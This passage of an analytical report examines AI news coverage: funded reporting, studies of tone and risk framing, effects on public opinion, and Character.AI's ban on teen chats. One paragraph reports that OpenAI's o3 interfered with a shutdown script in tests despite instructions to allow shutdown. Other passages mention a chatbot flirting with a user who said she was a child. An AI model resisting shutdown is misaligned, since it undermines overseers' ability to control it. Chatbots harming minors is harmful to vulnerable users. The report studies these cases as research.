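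Like Tarbell, the Pulitzer Center wants reporters to examine powerful institutions, but it especially emphasizes local reporting. Its *New Cohort of Fellows Will Ask the 'Tough Questions' About AI* announced eight fellows on four continents for 2025. Their subjects included the AI supply chain, the environmental impact of data centres and other infrastructure, and the effect of chatbots on mental health.

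### The evidence behind four funded stories

Reporters with Tarbell's support have relied on several kinds of evidence. In the four examples here, the basic facts are firmer than the interpretation.

For the energy package, MIT Technology Review's reporters worked with researchers who measured the electricity used by the chips running openly available models. The reporters doubled the measurements to estimate the total, including cooling and other equipment. By that estimate, a small version of Meta's Llama model needed about 114 joules to answer a question, and the largest needed about 6,706. The reporters couldn't measure the most popular chatbots because the companies wouldn't share the data. Google later put the median text request to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, which is within the reporters' range.

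Another story concerned a model that sabotaged its own shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown script even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, it interfered in 79 of 100. Although the behaviour is well documented, its cause is unclear. The model might have been acting on something like a drive to survive, as a headline about survival instincts would imply, or its training might simply have rewarded finishing the task.

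Stories about circular deals draw on company announcements. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. A month later AMD, a rival chipmaker, gave OpenAI the right to acquire about 10% of its shares as OpenAI bought and installed AMD's chips. Nobody disputes that these deals were meant to help OpenAI pay for its suppliers' chips, but it is harder to tell whether they made demand for AI look larger than it was. Suppliers in many industries help customers pay, and the answer depends on revenue that OpenAI had yet to earn.

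NBC's story on OpenAI's subpoenas had the simplest evidence, since the nonprofits that received the subpoenas had the documents, though OpenAI's motive was still open to argument.

### Tone and subjects in AI news since ChatGPT

Researchers have studied AI news as a whole much more than they have studied funded reporters. None of the studies below separates reporters with outside funding from others. The Washington Examiner reviewed fellows' articles but gave no counts. The studies can still show what kind of coverage these reporters are adding to.

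The largest study comes from the European Commission's research service and the European Parliament's science media hub. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) collected 293,729 articles about generative AI from mainstream outlets worldwide, from January 2022 to July 2025. Coverage stayed below 1,000 articles a month throughout 2022 and had grown twelvefold by June 2023. A machine-learning model sorted the articles by tone. Positive articles were the largest group throughout, and under 30% of all articles were negative. Many of the positive headlines were about start-ups that had raised money or won prizes, so the tone partly reflects what companies announce rather than what reporters think of AI.

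Results on tone depend heavily on what researchers count. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines, found that most were neutral, with 18.3% positive and 5.1% negative. Carma, a media monitoring company, judged 57% of coverage optimistic, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides a baseline from before ChatGPT. For that study, trained students coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal by whether each stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks.

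| Study | Material | Period | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers | July 2021 to June 2022 | 46% | 37% |
| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | 293,729 articles worldwide | January 2022 to July 2025 | Largest group | Under 30% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 to July 2025 | 18.3% | 5.1% |
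| Carma, in Middle East AI News | 12,000 articles, 500 outlets | 2025 | 57% | Not given |

These figures can't show a trend, because each study used different outlets and a different definition. Positive coverage outweighed negative coverage in the material each study sampled, but the balance varied by outlet. In the baseline year, 58% of the Wall Street Journal's articles stressed benefits, while half of the Washington Post's stressed costs.

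North American news is more negative about AI than news from several other regions, but less negative about AI than about other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 AI articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models write the moral of each article, reduce it to keywords such as "risk" or "progress", and rate the tone. They estimated that 33% of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Of the North American outlets' articles on other subjects, 41% were negative.

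That comparison is weakened by the prompts Piper and Pearman published, which ask how a story represents AI and so don't suit articles on other subjects. They also found that North American AI articles were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, and that the gap fell to 5 points once they adjusted for tone. They take this as a sign that the caution comes largely from a general habit of negative reporting. But a story that warns readers usually has a negative tone, so the adjustment probably removes some real concern about AI along with the habit. The Chinese sample also included the state-owned China Daily, whose editors have less freedom to be negative.

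Business is the main subject almost everywhere. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. According to a summary of the paper, a business-centred view of AI dominated in every region, and risk and ethics were a secondary theme in Europe and North America. Only 9% of the articles focused on language models. Of these, 82.5% mentioned ChatGPT and 2.5% mentioned Anthropic's Claude. Two of the five main themes in the study of headlines were about markets and investment.

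*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy, a category broad enough to include both a profitable new product and mass unemployment. In Carma's more specific figures, stories about businesses adopting AI got nearly ten times as much attention as stories about disruption to workers.

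In its lists, Tarbell asks for work on several subjects that this coverage neglects, including effects on workers. Tarbell's donors may have their own reasons for choosing those subjects, but a funder who wanted only to fill gaps would have chosen some of them too.

### How much of it is about catastrophe

The best count of risks in AI news covers 27 countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that reported a harm or risk, summarise each one and sort it into a category. An article could count in more than one:

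| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive images, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy, water, mining | 1.9% |

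Existential risk therefore appeared in about 7% of the articles that reported harm and about 3% of all the AI articles collected. Someone who reads only specialist newsletters could easily get a different impression. But the existential risk category leaves out some of the AI safety movement's worries, because Allaham and colleagues put help with building biological weapons under content safety.

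The figures are also rough. The researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. They left out six of the twelve categories because it did so badly on them. They could collect only 26% of the articles they looked for, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. The sample probably contains too little work by specialist AI reporters, since several of the newspapers and business news services that employ them charge readers.

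Coverage of extreme risk has probably grown since ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few of their 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive job losses. Few articles used words like "superintelligence", and those that did tended to criticise them as hype. By 2025, according to Carma, loss of human control had become the leading reason that coverage gave for distrusting AI. None of these samples includes 2026, so they don't measure how that year's events affected coverage.

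Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles on harm compared with 6.8%. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked more closely at 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets. When covering AI failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about machines that might escape control or wipe out humanity.

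Right-leaning outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36% of their articles against 25% for left-leaning outlets. They complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that treated applicants of colour unfairly and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. A funder that asks for stories on "bias" could therefore get either kind of coverage.

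### Who gets quoted

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from the first three months of 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. That is twice the share Nielsen gives for industry in six British outlets in 2018, though one American newspaper is hardly comparable with them. Only 3.5% of the people the articles mentioned came from civil society groups. Barakat doesn't say how many articles were in the sample.

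An article's tone is closely tied to its sources. In the year before ChatGPT, 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake if they were describing their own system, which is sensible because professors can favor their own inventions as much as companies do. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, seven of which stressed drawbacks.

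The sources may not have caused the difference, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the company and one covering a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer. But the gap is wide enough that an editor who wants better AI coverage could reasonably start by requiring every story to include at least one informed source with no commercial interest in the subject.

### Complaints from opposite sides

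Nieman Lab quotes the computer scientist David Reid giving media reporting on AI two out of ten. Critics often agree that AI news deserves such a low mark but disagree about why.

Many people think reporters repeat what companies tell them. Barakat's evidence includes the New York Times calling people from technology companies "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", as if real expertise came from inside the industry. The newspaper's habit is partly defensible, because companies do keep their best systems and data to themselves, but that secrecy is also why reporters should be slow to take their word.

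Reporters can quote a company without accepting what it says. At the New York Times, 38% of the articles that quoted only interested parties still stressed drawbacks, because the reporters added their own criticism. Vicsek and colleagues also found few grand claims about AI in the three American newspapers, and these were usually a sentence or two from someone in the industry. Articles more often said that AI had disappointed people.

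A study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023 likewise found more doubt and conflict than hype. But João Magalhães, one of its two authors, argues in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* that reporters presented AI as inevitable and so served the interests of large technology companies. He wanted more space for people who reject the way companies are introducing AI. His criticism applies equally to worried coverage, since an article about unstoppable AI taking everyone's job also implies that readers have no choice.

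Other critics think the news exaggerates danger. *The New York Times*, a commentary in the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, accuses the newspaper of distorting reality in a feature on people who had developed delusions while talking to ChatGPT. One was a Manhattan accountant who became convinced that he was living in a false reality. Stories like this can make a rare problem look common, and a handful of cases can't show whether the chatbot caused the delusions or fed ones that had already begun. But the feature's subtitle said that this happened to "some people", and reporters usually have to find individual cases before anyone can measure how common a problem is.

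Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains instead that reporters passed on warnings of extinction without telling readers who funded the organisations behind them. It names the donors Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The criticism was fair for stories that quoted such organisations as neutral experts, but it doesn't show that the warnings were false. Since 2025, reporters have regularly covered the donors.

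Forecasts cause problems for both hopeful and fearful reporters. In January 2023 a site that the European researchers class as an unverified source reported that AI might generate 90% of online content by 2025. Judging by the link in Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues, the site had taken the story from Yahoo Finance. Unlike many headlines, this one said "could" and credited an expert, but it didn't explain how the expert arrived at 90%, so the figure spreads more easily than the doubt about it.

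Good specialist reporting would explain how a forecast was made and how accurate the forecaster's earlier ones were. It would also treat academic sources carefully. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which found many bold claims with little support. The review covered research rather than news, but a reporter who cites such a paper may lend a journal's authority to a guess. Optimistic forecasts deserve the same care. Before ChatGPT, articles that quoted only people with a stake in a product were almost four times as likely to predict a better future as articles that quoted only people with no stake.

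The neglect of people outside rich countries is harder to measure, partly because both studies by Allaham and his colleagues include only articles in English. They cover African and Asian outlets but leave out most of what people in those regions read. The results still suggest that priorities differ. In their six-country study, 45% of South African articles on harm dealt with economic, social or environmental effects, compared with 37% of American ones. African outlets gave existential risk less space than outlets in any other region did.

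Tarbell's October list includes policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, along with developments in China. It doesn't include India, which has more than a billion people, or any country in Africa or Latin America, though Tarbell's story grants are open to reporters anywhere. The list's focus makes sense for stories about how companies build AI, since the leading ones are in the United States and China, but it makes less sense for stories about what AI does to people. The Pulitzer Center's practice of paying reporters to investigate their own communities is therefore a useful addition.

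## What coverage does to public understanding of advanced AI

News about AI can change what people know about it, how important they think it is compared with other issues, and whether they consider it good or dangerous. A story with few readers can also matter if a company or official reacts to it. The evidence is strongest for effects on whether people see AI as dangerous, because researchers can show people different texts and compare their answers. It is weakest for effects on companies and officials, where most claims rest on the fact that the reaction came after the story.

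### What people know

Almost every American adult has heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in a February survey of 5,119 adults, 48% had heard or read a lot about it and another 48% a little. The share who had heard a lot was only 26% in 2022 but had already reached 47% by 2025, so the past year's news seems to have added little, though Pew also changed the question slightly.

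People can hear a lot about AI without understanding it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They asked how language models such as ChatGPT work and offered a possible 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. Only 24% chose the right one, prediction techniques, rather than a fixed set of rules or a form of intelligence that replicates how the human brain works.

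Random guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, so many respondents must have had a wrong idea rather than no idea. But the question was a little unfair. Language models run on neural networks, which engineers loosely based on the brain, so someone who had read a decent explainer might have picked that option.

It is hard to tell how much of what people know about advanced AI comes from the news, because many can judge the technology for themselves. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center. Researchers could test the effect of coverage by giving a random half of a group of volunteers a specialist newsletter for a few months and then quizzing everyone.

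### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint by Nirit Weiss-Blatt and others that extinction stories draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them Americans. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style differences wouldn't affect the answers.

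The catastrophe headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If such headlines also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
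|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
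| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they tested many hypotheses. The only change that meets this threshold is a rise in concern about present harms. The largest change in the table is a fall that narrowly misses it. The third experiment was bigger and didn't reproduce the fall, so chance is the most likely explanation. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems, a more careful claim than the paper's title.

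The experiments don't test one version of the complaint, that stories about catastrophe displace other coverage. The control group read nothing, so the comparison shows the effect of reading an extra story about catastrophe. On a real front page, that story takes the place of another, perhaps one about a wrongful arrest. Critics also worry about legislators' time and donors' money, which a survey of the public can't measure.

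### How long an effect lasts

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether a short text could change people's views on policy. Some respondents read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician that presented automation and AI as good for the economy, bad for it, or possibly both. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised the share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

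About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no difference between the groups. The effect had probably faded, but the follow-up was too small to show that it had disappeared. With roughly 750 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 7 points or more. That is slightly larger than the biggest effect in the original experiment, so half of the effect could have remained undetected.

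These statements weren't news stories, and respondents had to answer questions about them correctly before they could continue. Few newspaper readers pay that much attention. But newspaper readers see story after story for years, and no experiment with a single text can measure the cumulative effect.

Other experiments also found that wording affects people's views of AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. The positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. In an older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read descriptions of AI as social progress supported it more than people who read descriptions of it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference,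 so illustrating AI stories with the Terminator may do less harm than one would expect.

A much larger change followed a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it.

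It makes sense that newcomers are easier to persuade, and most newspaper readers are newcomers to this subject. But a news story would probably have a much smaller effect, because the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, and a talk followed by a discussion is far more intense than an article. There was also no comparison group.

### What people think important

The public worries about AI but doesn't rank it high among society's problems. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants people to demand AI regulation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

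That October the group tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

This ranking is useful to campaigners, but it doesn't measure whether people would act. Battiston and colleagues gave respondents a chance to sign real petitions about AI. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. The Seismic test also had just three messages per theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

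Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They blame psychological factors, such as people's reluctance to think about death. A simpler explanation may be that the warnings were prominent among people who follow AI, but most of the public seldom came across them. In the 27-country count by Allaham and his colleagues, existential risk appeared in only about 3% of AI articles.

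Their best evidence that news can put AI on the agenda comes from search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The timing fits the test results, because those stories were about somebody's child. But people who search for a phrase aren't typical of the public, and a rise from near zero may still be small.

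### What surveys can't show about the news

In October 2026, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared its staff's expectations of AI with those of the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. This gap alone does not show that journalists failed to tell the public what was coming.

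But the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so ignorance of current systems can't explain much of the gap. Anthropic's employees also differ from the public in ways unrelated to the news. They can see models that the company hasn't released, they benefit if it succeeds, and people who expect great things from AI are more likely to apply for a job there. The survey would probably have found a gap even if everyone surveyed had read the same news.

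Stanford HAI (2026) reports a similar gap on jobs, with 73% of AI experts and 23% of the public positive about AI's effect. Media coverage may not explain all of this gap, because an expert whose skills are in demand has less reason to worry about work than a typist does.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that people surveyed in Switzerland accepted AI less in 2023 than in 2022 and wanted more human control over it. The paper suggests that news of chatbots' errors and biases probably played a major role in this change. But millions of people tried ChatGPT in that period and could see its errors for themselves.

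Questioning the same people repeatedly helps show whether coverage changes their opinions. Brewer and colleagues did this with a panel of Americans and found that use of technology news predicted later changes in support for AI. Even then, people choose how much technology news to read, and whatever draws them to it may also change their opinions.

American opinion about AI has hardly changed in the past year. In June 2026, 52% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited. A year earlier the figures were 50% and 10%. The steady totals may mean that news has little effect on people's general mood about AI, or that hopeful and frightening stories cancel out.

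Americans also distrust most of the institutions involved. Two-thirds don't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrust the companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*.

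Reporters may therefore be relying on the people their readers trust least. In Barakat's sample of New York Times articles, two-thirds of the people quoted worked in the technology industry. But Anthropic's question was about power rather than honesty, so it doesn't show whether readers believe what those people say. Journalists also have a trust problem, since only a quarter of Americans trust most news most of the time, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

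### Who reaches the public

One percent of American adults would be about 2.6 million people, more than 200 times the number who subscribed to Transformer in April 2026.

The Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report shows where people get their news. These global figures come from eMarketer's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach* and, for television, from Press Gazette:

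| Source of news | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Social media and video networks | 54% |
| Television | 52% |
| News organisations' own sites and apps | 51% |
| Independent creators | 27% |
| AI chatbots | 10% |

The categories overlap, since most creators publish on social media, and the figures cover all news, not just news about AI. The figures still suggest that a specialist reporter who wants to inform the public needs a bigger outlet. Television remains the main news source for people aged 45 and over, according to The Jerusalem Post, so a fellow at NBC can reach many people who would never open a newsletter about AI. This is the best argument for the Tarbell Center's policy of placing fellows in large newsrooms. The drawback is that one fellow produces a small part of what such a newsroom publishes.

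Creators reach more than a quarter of respondents, who on average consider them less trustworthy and more biased than traditional sources. Judging creators' influence by the size of their audiences may therefore overstate it.

Chatbots are a small source of news so far. Weekly use for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but only 1% of respondents call AI their main source, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Press Gazette reports that use isn't rising in Britain or the United States. Use is higher among 18- to 24-year-olds, 17% of whom get news from chatbots every week, according to The Decoder.

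Chatbots could matter more to the dispute over donors than one would expect from those numbers. The Decoder reports that 44% of users trust news from AI and only 4% regularly click through to the sources. Disclosure rules written for web pages don't cover chatbot summaries, which can leave out the note about who paid for a grant-funded investigation, and hardly any users would find the note themselves.

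### Character.AI and the claim of impact

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, claims that one of its stories had a direct effect on an AI company.

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots that imitate real or fictional characters. In October 2025 Effie Webb, who had recently joined the Bureau as a tech fellow, reported that the site hosted a bot called "Bestie Epstein", modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The bot had logged more than 3,000 conversations, and it kept flirting with Webb after she told it she was a child. On October 29 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. *Children and chatbots* (2025), published in the Bureau's newsletter, The Spark, says the announcement came a week after Webb's report and calls such a quick response "almost unheard of in the tech world".

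The company had been under pressure for much longer than a week. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that in 2024 the BBC found bots on the site that imitated two dead British teenagers. Several families had sued, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming obsessed with one of the bots. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating Character.AI and six other companies over their chatbots' effects on children.

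The campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) had also tested Character.AI. In September 2025, it reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversations through accounts registered to children. The day before the ban, senators announced a bill that would bar everyone under 18 in the United States from AI companion apps, according to SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens from speaking* (2025).

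When Character.AI announced that it would ban children from talking to its chatbots, it cited "recent news reports raising questions" and questions from regulators, as Futurism noted, but didn't mention the lawsuits. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits and that new research on the risks of chatbots was part of the reason. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) instead attributed the ban to growing pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits".

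The company's silence about the lawsuits is weak evidence that they played no part in the ban, because a defendant has good reason not to say that a lawsuit made it change its product. The news reports it mentioned could include those by the BBC, Fortune and others as well as Webb's. The company is also unlikely to have planned the ban in a week, since it came with a new system for checking users' ages and cut off a group at the core of the company's business. Webb's story may have influenced the timing or added to the case for a ban, but the ban would probably have come without it.

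If coverage brought the ban forward by even a month, it would have spared many teenagers some risk, because Character.AI had more than 6 million daily users, who spent over an hour a day on the site on average. This assumes the ban was good for them. Webb welcomed it but worried about teenagers who relied on the bots for company and suddenly lost them. She began reporting on chatbot addiction and withdrawal.

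Narrower results are easier to credit to her reporting. Character.AI took down several of the bots that the Bureau had flagged. After Webb reported that scammers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr were using AI to impersonate real lawyers, the body that regulates solicitors in England and Wales published a series of scam alerts. The Bureau is the source for the claim about the alerts and has an interest in it, but the response matches the story closely. The lawsuits may provide better evidence about the ban if they bring out internal documents that show when the company made its decision.
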